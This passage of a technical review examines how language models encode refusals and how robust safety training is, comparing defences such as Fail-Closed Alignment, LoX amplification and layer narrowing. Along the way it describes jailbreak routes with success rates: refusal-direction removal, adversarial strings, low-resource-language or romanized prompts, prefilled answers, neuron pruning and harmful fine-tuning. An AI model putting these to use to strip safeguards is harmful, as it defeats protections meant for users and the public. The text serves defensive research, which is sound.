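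Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a detector for unsafe prompts. On prompts that use persuasion to get around refusals, the detector was 75% accurate for one Qwen model, while a separate safety classifier was 17.8% accurate. The detector could help a company that runs its own models, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without it.

Translation can also separate the two steps. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) translated 385 harmful prompts into 17 languages besides English. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model failed to refuse about 8% of the prompts in languages with the most training data, such as English and Spanish, and over 70% in languages with much less, such as Swahili and Yoruba.

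In Swahili, Hindi and similar languages, a simple classifier could still separate harmful from harmless prompts using the model's activations. Its score was at least 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the activations often didn't reach far enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifier did little better than guessing in the later layers, so the recognition of harm seems to have failed too. (A classifier can also pick up information that the model itself never uses, so a high score doesn't prove that the model recognized the harm.)

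One possible remedy is to strengthen the link between the two steps, and *HARC* (2026) proposes a fine-tuning method that does this.

### A safety subspace in the weights

Fine-tuning attacks change a model's weights, so how the weights store safety may matter more than the number of directions in the activations. If safety occupied its own small subspace (a limited set of directions) in the weights, a developer might be able to protect it.

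An early study seemed to find that refusals depend on a small part of a model. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched two Llama 2 chat models for individual weights, and for "ranks" (simple components that add up to a weight matrix), that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary tasks. Removing less than 3% of the weights, or fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks in each matrix, made the smaller model comply with most harmful requests and kept most of its accuracy on ordinary tests. More recent attacks on several models have likewise targeted a few thousand "safety-critical" neurons, as Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) describe in *Addition by Subtraction*.

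However, Wei and colleagues got this result only by excluding the parts that ordinary tasks also rely on. When they removed just the most important rank for safety, accuracy on ordinary tests fell from 58% to 38%. Ordinary tasks seem to rely on most of the parts that matter most for safety.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether five Llama and Qwen models have a safety subspace. They compared each model's weights before and after alignment training to find the directions in which the weights had changed most. If these directions carried safety specifically, harmful fine-tuning should affect them more than useful fine-tuning does.

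The directions contained about the same share of the weight changes from training on harmful answers as from training on math problems. Keeping only the part of a change that lay along these directions, rather than an equally large random part, made the math training more useful and the harmful training more harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the directions strongly affect behavior in general.

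In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% math problems and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the weight change along the supposed safety directions. The models became less harmful but also lost much of what they had learned about math, so a developer couldn't use these directions to filter out only the harmful part of the training.

The two studies' findings are compatible because they address different questions. Wei and colleagues showed that a small, carefully chosen edit can break refusals. Ponkshe and colleagues showed that the main directions of alignment training aren't specific to safety. They ranked directions by how much the weights had changed, so their method could miss a small change with a large effect on refusals.

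Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and useful prompts produce activations in largely overlapping subspaces. This doesn't rule out a refusal direction. Two sets of activations that share 99 of their 100 main directions would score 0.99 on the paper's overlap measure, even if the remaining direction controlled every refusal.

Freezing a model's safety region might not protect it against fine-tuning, even if that region is well defined. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Llama 2 model on 50 examples from a general instruction dataset, after which it failed to refuse 91% of harmful requests. Freezing the 48% of weights that mattered most for safety left that figure at 91%, and freezing 67% lowered it only to 85%. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism, in which case an attacker doesn't need to find or damage that mechanism.

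Some recent work still describes safety in terms of small subspaces, but defines them by how sensitive a behavior is to changes in the weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that unrelated fine-tuning can disturb safety because it doesn't move the weights at random. If it did, it would almost never disturb safety, since a random direction in a space with a billion dimensions has, on average, only a ten-millionth of its squared length in any given 100-dimensional subspace. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), the damage depends both on how sensitive refusals are to the most critical directions and on how far fine-tuning moves the weights along them. Such a sensitive subspace could exist even if, as Ponkshe and colleagues' results would suggest, useful training also relies on it.

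### How far the comparison with brittle features goes

A refusal direction resembles a brittle feature in that it predicts the response safety training rewards and an attacker can easily cancel it. But a brittle feature is one that a small change to the input can reverse, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from inside the model, without limiting how much this changed the activations.

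The robust network in the example with 100 clusters resists small changes to its input, yet its last step depends on a single direction. Similarly, a language model could refuse harmful requests however they are worded and still stop refusing when someone removes one direction. The single-direction result therefore shows that refusals are easy to tamper with, but not that they depend on brittle cues.

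Attacks on prompts are better evidence for the comparison with brittle features. Arditi and colleagues studied one meaningless string that makes a small Qwen model comply with harmful requests. Adding it to a harmful prompt reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless prompt, while random strings of the same length had little effect. The parts of the model that contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the added string. Wollschläger and colleagues found added text that suppressed one of their independent directions and jailbroke the model 36% of the time. An attacker can therefore suppress at least some refusal directions through the prompt.

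The closest match to the image case may be in how models recognize harm. When Ifebi and colleagues wrote harmful Korean prompts in the Latin alphabet, the Llama model failed to refuse 99% of them. The words were the same, but changing the script seems to have disrupted the model's recognition of harm before the refusal direction became involved. The change replaces almost every character, so it isn't small in the sense used for images.

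These two weaknesses need different remedies. Better recognition of harm, perhaps with more features, could make refusals withstand unusual wording and other languages. But it would do little against someone who edits the activations if all those features still feed into one refusal signal. To resist that attack, a model would need several routes from recognizing harm to refusing, with no single direction common to all of them.

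## Experiments that change how many directions carry safety

Suppose a model should refuse ten harmful prompts and has ten internal signals. Each signal has a value of 1 when active and triggers a refusal when its value is above 0.5. How easily an attacker can stop the refusals depends on which signals each prompt activates.

If every prompt switches on all ten signals, they always rise and fall together, so they form a single direction. The ten activation vectors are identical, their stable rank is 1, and removing that direction sets every signal to zero.

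If each prompt switches on a different signal, the ten vectors are perpendicular and their stable rank is 10. Removing their average direction removes only a tenth of each vector's squared length. Each active signal falls from 1 to 0.9, so the model still refuses every prompt. But each refusal depends on one signal, so an attacker who wants an answer to one prompt can get it by removing that prompt's signal.

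One signal can back up another only if some prompts activate both. Suppose the signals are arranged in a circle and each prompt activates two neighboring signals. Removing any one signal still leaves every prompt with at least one working signal, and removing the average direction only lowers the active signals to 0.8.

| Signals each prompt switches on | Stable rank | Refusals lost by removing one signal | Refusals lost by removing the average direction |
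|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| One of its own | 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Two neighbors in a circle | 5 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The circle has backups but only half the stable rank of the arrangement without them, so a higher stable rank doesn't mean more redundancy. An attacker can defeat the backup for one prompt by removing the diagonal direction between that prompt's two signals, which sets both to zero. The model would still refuse the other nine prompts.

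### Refusals that begin with different words

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets found that refusals in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model look much like the top row of the table. For sets of 60 harmful prompts, Labunets took the activations on each prompt and subtracted the average activations on harmless prompts. The resulting vectors had a stable rank of about 1 to 3, out of a possible 60. The rank is low partly because of how it is measured, since any shift that all harmful prompts share will dominate the total. But an attacker who uses the standard refusal direction removes that same shared shift.

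Labunets traces the low rank to the way refusals begin. When a developer trains a model to start its answer with the word *r*, the gradient at the last layer for prompt *i* is

$$g_i=-w_r+Wp_i$$

where *w*ᵣ is the output vector for that word, the columns of *W* are the output vectors for all words, and *p*ᵢ contains the model's current predictions. Training moves the activations against the gradient, and so toward *w*ᵣ. If every refusal begins with "I", every harmful prompt gets a push toward the same vector.

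A short lemma makes this precise. Write the training targets as a matrix *E* with one row per refusal and one column per word, and put a 1 in the column of the word that begins the refusal. Then

$$\text{stable rank}(E)=\frac{1}{\text{frequency of the most common first word}}$$

The stable rank is 1 if all the refusals begin with the same word, and 2 if half of them do, no matter how varied the other half is. If the refusals are split equally among sixteen opening words, the stable rank is 16.

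The lemma covers the targets, and only some of their variety reaches the activations. As Labunets paired the same prompts with more varied openings, the stable rank of the last-layer gradients rose but soon leveled off, because the model's own predictions stayed the same. The stable rank roughly doubled from the last layer to the middle layers, where the refusal direction has the most effect. These gradients are also only partly linked to the refusal direction. Small training steps moved the middle-layer activations mainly along an axis whose average cosine similarity with that direction was 0.56.

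To test whether varied openings make refusals harder to remove, Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words for the refusals. At the first point in training where each copy refused at least 60% of the questions, copies trained on more openings had a higher stable rank and lost fewer refusals when Labunets removed a single direction. The largest loss at any point in training was 55 percentage points with eight openings (22 of the 40 questions) and 37.5 with sixteen (15 questions). These two losses occurred at different stages of training, so they are not directly comparable.

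The experiment directly manipulates the spread of refusals, which most studies of refusal directions do not. But it is a small test on one small model, and the attacker could remove only one direction. Labunets left attacks on several directions for later work. In the arrangement with one signal per prompt, removing the average direction fails because the average is a poor match for any single prompt. An attacker could instead remove ten directions, which is not many in a model with 2,048 dimensions. Labunets notes that this would work only if the directions carried over to new prompts and the model stayed useful without them.

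### Training a model to refuse without its refusal directions

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* tries to create backups. Its authors, Coalson and Hong, call ordinary safety training "fail-open" because the model complies when one part of its refusal mechanism fails. Their method repeats three steps, usually for ten rounds:

1. Search the current model for a refusal direction.
2. Remove this direction, along with all those found in earlier rounds, at every layer and every position in the text.
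3. Train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful prompts while the directions are missing. At the same time, with nothing removed, keep its answers to 4,700 harmless prompts close to the original model's.

If the columns of *Q* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions found so far, the second step replaces each activation vector **h** with

$$\mathbf{h}-QQ^{\top}\mathbf{h}$$

Nothing along the old directions survives this, so the model can lower its training loss only by finding another way to refuse.

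One comparison in the study comes close to separating redundancy from the number of directions. Coalson and Hong trained a second version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, removing only the newest direction in each round so that the model could fall back on the older ones. Both versions had five directions that each made the model refuse more than a fifth of harmless prompts when added alone. But when Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions found during training, the version trained without any of them still had a backup and complied with 1% of harmful prompts, while the other complied with 97%.

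This test favors the full method, which trained the model specifically to withstand the removal of those ten directions. A real attacker would look for whatever took their place. Coalson and Hong came closer to this by using two methods to search each finished model for a new refusal direction. Removing it led four models to comply with 2.5% of harmful prompts on average, and 17% in the worst case. Before the training, the same attacks had succeeded between 44% and 93% of the time. None of these tests removed both the ten known directions and a newly found one.

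The main evaluation used six types of prompt attack on five models. The average success rate fell from about 28% to 1.6%.

| Model | Average attack success | Compliance with harmless prompts that look harmful | Conversation score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 14.2% → 1.0% | 72% → 46% | 6.0 → 5.5 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 10.9% → 0.5% | 98% → 92% | 6.4 → 6.1 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 40.9% → 1.1% | 98% → 88% | 6.8 → 6.4 |
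| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 47.5% → 4.6% | 100% → 76% | 6.8 → 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 28.5% → 1.1% | 94% → 96% | 7.0 → 7.1 |

Average compliance with ordinary requests fell only slightly, from about 98% to 97%. Compliance fell more on borderline requests, such as questions that use violent words innocently. The Llama 2 and larger Gemma models each refused about a quarter more of these than before, though the test contained only 50 prompts.

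Backups may not be the only way to get this much resistance to prompts. Latent adversarial training trains a model against harmful changes to its activations, without trying to build separate pathways. The same attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time against models trained this way and 1.6% of the time against models with backups, a difference that could be due to chance. But the models without backups complied with fewer harmless prompts, 77.6% on average compared with 88.5%.

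The backups also failed against some attacks. Reversing the order of the words in a request still worked 21.5% of the time on the larger Gemma model. Coalson and Hong also wrote the first few words of a compliant answer themselves and let the model continue. The Llama 3 model, which had done best against prompts, then gave harmful answers more than 83% of the time. Anyone who has downloaded a model can start its answer this way, without training it or finding any directions.

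Coalson and Hong tested models by switching off neurons important to safety. Three of four ordinary models complied with at least 85% of harmful prompts after losing less than 8% of their accuracy on general tests. Models with the new training lost about 19% before compliance first passed 85%. This is some evidence that the backups extend beyond the directions used in training. Coalson and Hong didn't set out to resist fine-tuning and report no hostile fine-tuning of their models, so this is their closest test of it. The results don't show how long the backups would last against an attacker who trains on harmful examples, because fine-tuning can weaken several pathways at once.

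### Giving the model less room

Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, argue that models with fewer dimensions are harder to attack, the opposite of what the high-dimension hypothesis would predict. They suggest that wide models represent abstract ideas along clean, straight directions, which makes those ideas easy for an attacker to find and control.

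In one experiment, linear classifiers were trained to tell prompts about positive emotions from prompts about negative ones, using activations from models of different widths. The classifiers were clearly more accurate on models with more than about 2,000 hidden dimensions. Wider models also tend to have more parameters and more training, so width may not be the cause.

Their theoretical argument uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. For linear functions with weights of length at most *L*, on *N* normally distributed points in *D* dimensions, it is at most of order

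$$L\sqrt{\frac{D}{N}}$$

A linear classifier therefore has less freedom in fewer dimensions. But halving *D* lowers this limit by only about 29%, and a limit on fitting random labels is weak evidence about whether one particular concept has its own direction. Training can preserve a refusal direction even in a narrow layer if that direction is useful to the model.

Teo and colleagues narrowed models in two ways and then fine-tuned them. The first method inserts a layer that squeezes the activations into fewer dimensions and expands them again. The second applies a random projection inside one attention head in some or all of the model's layers. An attention head is a component that controls which earlier words the model draws on. The attack shifts the activations along a refusal direction so that the model answers harmful requests and refuses harmless ones. The table shows the share of harmful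 requests each model still refused under attack. The control columns are for models given the same kind of fine-tuning without the narrowing.

| Model | Undefended | Control for narrowed head | Narrowed head | Control for narrow layer | Narrow layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 3% | 66% | 94% | 55% | 95% |
| Gemma 1.1, 7 billion | 41% | 37% | 90% | 0% | 82% |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 11% | 14% | 89% | 8% | 23% |

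Narrowing a head looks better across the three models, but it seriously damaged the Llama 2 model's general ability. The model did extremely poorly on database queries, dialogue summaries and school arithmetic, and under attack it refused 63% of harmless requests. When Teo and colleagues narrowed eight heads in each layer, the model refused nearly all harmful requests but also at least 83% of harmless ones. They suspect the model had overfitted its small set of training refusals.

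It is also hard to see how narrowing one head could remove a refusal direction. The projection shrinks only the vectors that are compared to compute this head's attention weights, and the Llama 2 model has 32 heads per layer. The activations that the attacker shifts keep all 4,096 dimensions. The extra resistance may therefore come from disrupting the model and retraining it to refuse.

The inserted layer is a better test because it narrows the main activations. In the Llama 2 model, it reduced refusals of harmless requests under attack from 100% to 30% and kept performance on several general tests close to the original. Its width is reported as 2,048, half the usual number, in the main results, but as 64 in the same paper's list of training settings.

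Even here, the improvement may not come from the smaller number of dimensions. The inserted layer worked best right after the model's first layer, and every later layer could still spread its activations over the full width. When Teo and colleagues placed it after the last layer instead, the model refused only 45% of harmful requests under attack. A comparison with a full-width inserted layer would help show whether the narrowing matters.

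These results don't necessarily contradict the dimension version of the high-dimension hypothesis, because a layer's width is the number of dimensions available to all of a model's concepts, and refusal may use only a few of them. Teo and colleagues expect a concept that has one direction in a wide space to be split across several in a narrower one. If they are right, narrowing a model's layers could increase the encoding dimension of its refusals.

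### Amplifying a few directions in the weights

Unlike fine-tuning, steering attacks don't change the weights. The most direct experimental evidence about fine-tuning comes from *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025). LoX, short for low-rank extrapolation, strengthens a few directions instead of adding more.

The method needs a model's weights before and after safety training. For each weight matrix, it takes the change that safety training made, Δ*W*, and finds the *k* directions that contribute most to it. It then adds that part of the change a second time, multiplied by a factor α:

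$$W_{\text{new}}=W_{\text{base}}+\Delta W+\alpha\,U_kU_k^{\top}\Delta W$$

The columns of *U*ₖ are the chosen directions. Perin and colleagues set *k* to the smallest number of directions that, on their own, made the model as safe as the full safety training did. Six were enough for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that they had trained on 65,600 preference examples. Setting α to 1.25 made the parts of the change along these six directions 2.25 times as strong. The method involves no further training.

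They then fine-tuned the model on five datasets and measured how often it complied with 100 harmful requests.

| Fine-tuning data | Compliance without amplification | Compliance with amplification |
|---|---|---|
| School math problems | 11% | 0% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 32% | 9% |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 52% | 7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| 10 examples of an "absolutely obedient" assistant | 84.3% | 42.3% |

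The improvements are large, but the attacks were short, with about 100 training steps on the 100 harmful examples and about 20 on the ten obedience examples. The result in the last row is also an average of three runs, in which the amplified model complied with 12%, 38% and 77% of the requests. An attacker can keep the best run, and against that run the defense only lowered compliance from 90% to 77%.

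Amplification didn't always help. In a Llama 2 model with about a third as much safety training, it raised compliance after the obedience attack from 69.3% to 81.3%. In two Mistral models, it reduced compliance sharply after the same attack but by only three points after training on Alpaca. Perin and colleagues also tried fine-tuning at higher learning rates and for longer. At the highest learning rate on math problems, the amplified model did no better than the ordinary one in two of the six passes through the data, and worse in another.

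Before any attack, the model's helpfulness had already fallen from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale, and it answered some harmful requests with a bare "No". Amplifying the whole change in the same way lowered helpfulness further, to 1.53. After fine-tuning on Dolly, however, the amplified model was slightly more helpful than the ordinary one, so the method doesn't seem to prevent people from adapting the model.

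In Perin and colleagues' map of the surrounding weights, the ordinary model sits in a narrow safe region, close to a boundary beyond which it complies with harmful requests. Amplification moves the model farther from that boundary, so the same fine-tuning is less likely to push it across. This explanation is more convincing than their initial suspicion that fine-tuning erodes the main safety directions. They based that suspicion on these directions making up a smaller share of the total weight change after fine-tuning. In one model, the top ten fell from 39% of the change's length to 22%. But this share would fall even if fine-tuning left the safety directions untouched, because any new change elsewhere increases the total.

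For example, suppose a model refuses when a single refusal score is above 0.5, and fine-tuning lowers that score by 0.8. A model that starts at 1 falls to 0.2 and complies, while one that starts at 2.25 falls to 1.45 and still refuses. Both models rely on one direction with no backup, so if an attacker removes that direction, both scores fall to zero.

Perin and colleagues also varied the number of directions and the amplification together, which lets us compare the two. The table shows average compliance over three runs after the obedience attack. Without amplification, average compliance was 84.3%.

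| Directions amplified | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | α = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97.6% | 93.6% | 46.7% | 42.3% |
| 100 | 77.0% | 54.6% | 7.3% | 37.6% |
| 500 | 69.3% | 49.6% | 58.0% | 68.3% |
| All | 51.0% | 85.7% | 84.7% | Model broke down |

With six directions, stronger amplification reduced compliance. At the weakest setting, amplifying more directions helped. But adding directions at a fixed α also increases the total change to the weights, so the table can't fully separate the effect of the number of directions from the effect of strength. Too much of either made results worse, and the best result came from 100 directions at moderate strength. For fine-tuning on Alpaca, six directions did best at every strength.

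### Dimension, redundancy or strength

The four experiments changed different things and faced different attackers, so their success rates can't be ranked against each other.

| Experiment | What the attacker changes | What the researchers varied | Parameters | How far the attacks adapted to the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labunets | Activations | First words of refusals | 1 billion | New direction for each model, but only one removed |
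| Coalson and Hong | Mainly prompts | Earlier refusal directions removed during training | 2 to 14 billion | Three of six prompt attacks optimized on each defended model; one new direction removed at a time |
| Teo and colleagues | Mainly activations | Width of one layer or attention head | 7 billion | Mainly an existing steering attack |
| Perin and colleagues | Weights | Number and strength of amplified directions | 7 billion | Faster and longer fine-tuning, not designed for the defense |

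None of these experiments is a full adaptive evaluation, and an attacker who knew the defense would often have an obvious next move. If the defense relied on varied refusals, the attacker could remove several directions. If it relied on backups, the attacker could keep searching for new directions after removing the known ones. Someone with both the original and the amplified weights could find the strengthened directions and shrink them again. Perin and colleagues point out that this person would have little reason to do so, because the original model has no safety training.

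For attacks that remove directions, redundancy explains the results better than dimension does. Coalson and Hong's two versions of Llama 3 had the same number of directions that could noticeably cause refusals, but after all ten known directions were removed, one version complied with 1% of harmful prompts and the other with 97%. Labunets's results could reflect a benefit from dimension alone, or how badly one average direction fits a varied set of refusals.

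The evidence suggests that resistance to fine-tuning depends mostly on strength, meaning how far the model is from the point where it stops refusing. Perin and colleagues got most of their improvements from six directions. Their best result against the obedience attack used 100 directions, so adding dimensions may help somewhat. Redundancy might help as well, but nobody in these four studies took a model with known backups and fine-tuned it on harmful data.

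These explanations are compatible, because each property protects against a different attack. A stronger signal doesn't help if the attacker sets it to zero. Backups may not help much if each is barely strong enough to trigger a refusal and fine-tuning weakens them all together. A tamper-resistant model would probably need backups that are each much stronger than a refusal requires.

The experiments give little support to the capacity version of the hypothesis, though none was designed to test it. Coalson and Hong got nearly the same protection from training added weights equal to about 5% of the model's parameters as from training the whole model. Their 2-billion-parameter model also ended up about as resistant to prompt attacks as their 14-billion-parameter one.

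A more decisive experiment would fine-tune the two versions of Llama 3 on the same harmful examples, using several random seeds and training settings. The models are the same size and have similar numbers of refusal directions, so a large difference in how long their refusals lasted would be good evidence that redundancy helps against changes to the weights.

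## Whether the law covers safety training and changed weights

That experiment would show how long two models keep refusing, but developers couldn't use it to work out how large a model has to be. The law of robustness links a model's size to its smoothness, so developers might try to put a language model's numbers into it.

### An estimate of the parameters safety would need

Under the law, fitting *n* noisy examples smoothly takes about *nd* parameters. Suppose a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 100,000 safety examples. If we treat each prompt as a single activation vector with 4,096 coordinates, a common width for models of this size, *nd* is about 410 million. The model has about twenty times that many parameters, so capacity would not be the constraint.

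But the same parameters also have to store what the model learned in pretraining, its first and longest stage of training. If the model had to fit 15 trillion tokens of text smoothly, *nd* would be 1.5 quadrillion even with only 100 dimensions, far more parameters than any model has.

| What the model has to fit smoothly | *n* | *d* | *nd* | *nd* divided by 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety examples, one vector per prompt | 100,000 | 4,096 | 410 million | 0.05 |
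| Safety examples, 100 vectors per prompt | 100,000 | 409,600 | 41 billion | 5 |
| Pretraining text | 15 trillion | 100 | 1.5 quadrillion | 190,000 |

These estimates are illustrative and ignore constants and logarithms. The middle row treats a 100-token prompt as 100 separate vectors, which is closer to what the model receives. This choice alone moves the requirement from well below the model's size to well above it.

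The effective dimension of prompts could also be much lower than either figure. With *d* = 40, the safety examples would need only 4 million parameters. But Bubeck and Sellke point out that tightly packed data behave as if they had more dimensions, so a sphere of radius *r* acts like one with *d*/*r*² dimensions. If the prompts on one topic filled a sphere of radius 0.1, the relevant dimension would be 100 times larger.

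The requirement depends just as much on label noise. People disagree about borderline requests, so refusal labels are probably somewhat random. If 5% of them had the wrong sign, the requirement in the first row would be at most 19% of *nd*, or 78 million parameters. The law would set no minimum number of parameters if a simple rule decided every label.

The law applies only to a model that memorizes noise. Text is noisy because many different words can follow the same opening, so memorizing the noise means memorizing which word happened to come next. Developers usually show a model most of its text only once or a few times, and it memorizes little of it. The quadrillion figure is therefore an estimate of what it would take to memorize the internet smoothly, which safety does not require.

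We have no particular reason to expect prompts to satisfy isoperimetry either. Without that assumption, the bound from Wu and colleagues does not rule out a smooth fit with about *n* parameters, which is 100,000 for the safety examples and 15 trillion for the text. Their other bound, which holds at any model size, gives a minimum slope of about 1.4 for 15 trillion points in 100 dimensions and about 21 in ten dimensions. If text had only ten effective dimensions, a model could not memorize it smoothly with any number of parameters.

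The most serious problem is that the distance between two texts is a poor guide to whether they need the same answer. Smoothness is useful for photographs because two pictures with nearly the same pixels almost always show the same thing. But "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?" differ by one word and need different answers, so a good refusal function has to change abruptly between them. Translating the second question into Zulu changes nearly every token but not the right answer, and a small Lipschitz constant gives no protection over such a large distance. Even a model that satisfied the law's requirement could therefore be easy to jailbreak.

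### Smooth in the input, unstable in the weights

Tampering raises a further difficulty, because the law concerns changes to *x* and a tamperer changes the weights. Two small functions show how different these are. Each has two weights, *a* and *b*, and the model refuses when the output is positive:

$$f(x)=a\,b\,x,\qquad g(x)=a\tanh(b\,x)$$

(The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.)

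With *a* = 1,000 and *b* = 0.001, *f* outputs *x*. Its slope is 1 everywhere, so it is very smooth. But lowering *b* by 0.002 changes the output to −*x*, which reverses every answer.

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1,000, *g* has the opposite problem. Changing either weight by 0.1 doesn't reverse any of its answers, but moving the input from 0.001 to −0.001 changes the output from 0.76 to −0.76.

The first function also has a more stable form. If both weights are 1, *f* still outputs *x*, but an attacker has to change one of the weights by more than 1 to reverse the answers. Stability under weight changes therefore depends on how a network implements a function, while the Lipschitz constant depends only on the function itself. Anyone who holds the weights can change this stability by switching to another implementation of the same function.

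A law for weights would have to bound the attacker's effort. One way to write that effort is

$$C(\theta)=\min_{\theta'}\big\{\text{cost}(\theta\to\theta')\;:\;\text{harm}(\theta')\ge h,\ \text{usefulness}(\theta')\ge u\big\}$$

Let *C* be the least effort needed to turn the released weights θ into weights θ′ that are both harmful enough and useful enough for the attacker. A theorem supporting the capacity version of the high-dimension hypothesis would have to show that *C* is small for every model with few parameters. A theorem supporting the dimension version would have to show that *C* is small for every model whose refusals use few directions.

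The cost *C* can't be the distance between θ and θ′, since rewriting *f* changes that distance without changing what the model does. Computing, data or money would be better measures. *C* can't exceed what it would take to train a harmful model from scratch. The proof of the law of robustness doesn't help find a tighter upper limit, because it depends on how many functions a family contains, not on how easily someone can get from one to another.

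### Sharp directions and curved paths

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* deals with part of this problem, the damage that ordinary fine-tuning does to safety by accident. For a small change Δθ in the weights, it approximates the loss of safety as

$$\Delta u\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$$

where *F*, the Fisher information matrix, measures how quickly the model's answers to safety prompts change as the weights move in each direction. In a direction with a curvature of 100, moving the weights by 0.1 costs 0.5. In a direction with a curvature of 0.01, the same move costs 0.00005.

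This formula gives the dimension version some support. Suppose the total curvature is 100. If it all lies in one direction, the worst move of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5. If 100 directions share it equally, the worst move raises the loss by only 0.005. The average increase from a random move of that length is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the total curvature. Spreading safety out would help against an attacker who looks for the worst direction and can move only a fixed distance, but a real attacker can usually move farther.

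The researchers argue that safety lies in a few sharp directions and that fine-tuning tends to curve into them. A harmless task may at first push the weights almost at right angles to those directions. But the gradient changes as the weights move, and it can turn toward them. If γ measures how strongly the path bends this way, and *t* is the length of training, the loss of safety early on is at least about

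$$\tfrac18\,\gamma^2t^4$$

Doubling the training time would then multiply the damage by 16, which could explain why refusals sometimes seem to collapse suddenly. A defense that blocks movement along the sharp directions only at the start of training would fail, since the path bends into them later. When someone trains on harmful examples, though, the gradient probably points into the sharp directions from the first step.

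The theorem is less general than the paper's claim that this degradation is inevitable. It assumes that the path bends toward the sharp directions, and it covers only the early part of training.

The experiments used two small models, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, fully fine-tuning the Qwen model on 100 math problems raised its score from 1.24 to 3.42. The same training raised the Llama model's score only from 1.11 to 1.38, but training on bad medical advice raised it to 3.65. The researchers also measured the overlap between each weight change and the sharp directions. With full fine-tuning, the overlap was mostly higher for the datasets that did more damage. With LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights, the overlap did not clearly show which datasets did more damage.

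These results support the first half of the theory, that movement along sharp directions is associated with harm. They don't test the second half, because the researchers measured the overlap only after training and didn't track how the path bent. The evidence that there are only a few sharp directions also has a weakness, because the researchers estimated *F* from only 100 safe answers. If each answer contributes one gradient, the estimate can't contain more than 100 directions, however many the model uses.

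### How far the weights can move safely

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) report more optimistic results in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*. They moved the weights of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in random directions. The models' abilities barely changed within a certain distance, but beyond it the models lost them all. The researchers call the region within that distance a basin. Pretraining creates a large basin for basic language ability, and later training creates basins for safety, math and coding inside it.

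The worst direction had no basin, and even a short move along it destroyed every ability, including those an attacker would want to keep. Fine-tuning fell between the two cases. The path of an official update to Qwen2.5 looked like a random direction, while the path of ten steps on harmful examples was much steeper. Farther along that path, the model only repeated phrases such as "Sure, here is".

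Chen and colleagues then derived a guarantee by applying randomized smoothing to weights instead of pictures. Let *J* be a safety score between 0 and 1, and let ϵ be random noise with standard deviation σ in every weight. If fine-tuning moves the weights from θ to θ′, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta'+\epsilon)\big]\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}[J(\theta+\epsilon)]\big)-\frac{\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

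A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had an average safety score of at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003. The formula then guarantees a score above 0.5 after any fine-tuning, including the worst possible, that moves the weights a total distance of less than about 0.0038.

That distance is tiny compared with the noise itself, which moves the 7 billion weights by about 250 in total, more than 60,000 times as far. A single step of Adam, a common optimizer, at a learning rate of one millionth can change each weight by about a millionth, or about 0.08 in total, so even one very cautious training step can go beyond the guarantee. The guarantee also applies only after someone has added noise to the fine-tuned model, which an attacker has no reason to do.

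Extra parameters do not by themselves increase the guaranteed distance in the worst direction, which depends only on σ and the average score, although with more weights the same noise covers a larger total distance in random directions.

Chen and colleagues tried to enlarge the basin by fine-tuning a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model while adding noise to its weights at every step. The fine-tuned model could still hold a basic conversation under noise that made the original incoherent, and they report that basins can easily grow fivefold. But under noise it did no better than a model trained on the same data without pretraining, so they suggest using the method during pretraining instead. A fivefold increase in the 7-billion-parameter model's basin would raise the guaranteed distance to about 0.019, still less than that one Adam step. Chen and colleagues suspect that overparameterization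 makes basins easy to enlarge, which would support the capacity version, but this experiment used only one model size.

Their work also connects the two kinds of robustness. A language model looks up a stored vector for each token, so replacing a token in the prompt has the same effect as editing its stored vector. A model that withstood every weight change of a certain size would therefore withstand some changes to its prompts. (This argument doesn't apply to the function *g*, because its inputs are close to zero and only a huge change to *b* could have the same effect as a small change in *x*.) In practice the guarantee covers few replacements, such as swapping a word for the same word with a space in front of it. Robustness to changed prompts also doesn't make a model robust to changes in the rest of its weights.

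### Making harmful training slow

If a developer can't keep the weights from changing, slowing down harmful training might be enough. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) developed a theory of this for linear models in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* and tested the resulting method on deep networks. They call a model immunized if it is hard to fine-tune for harmful tasks but remains useful for other tasks.

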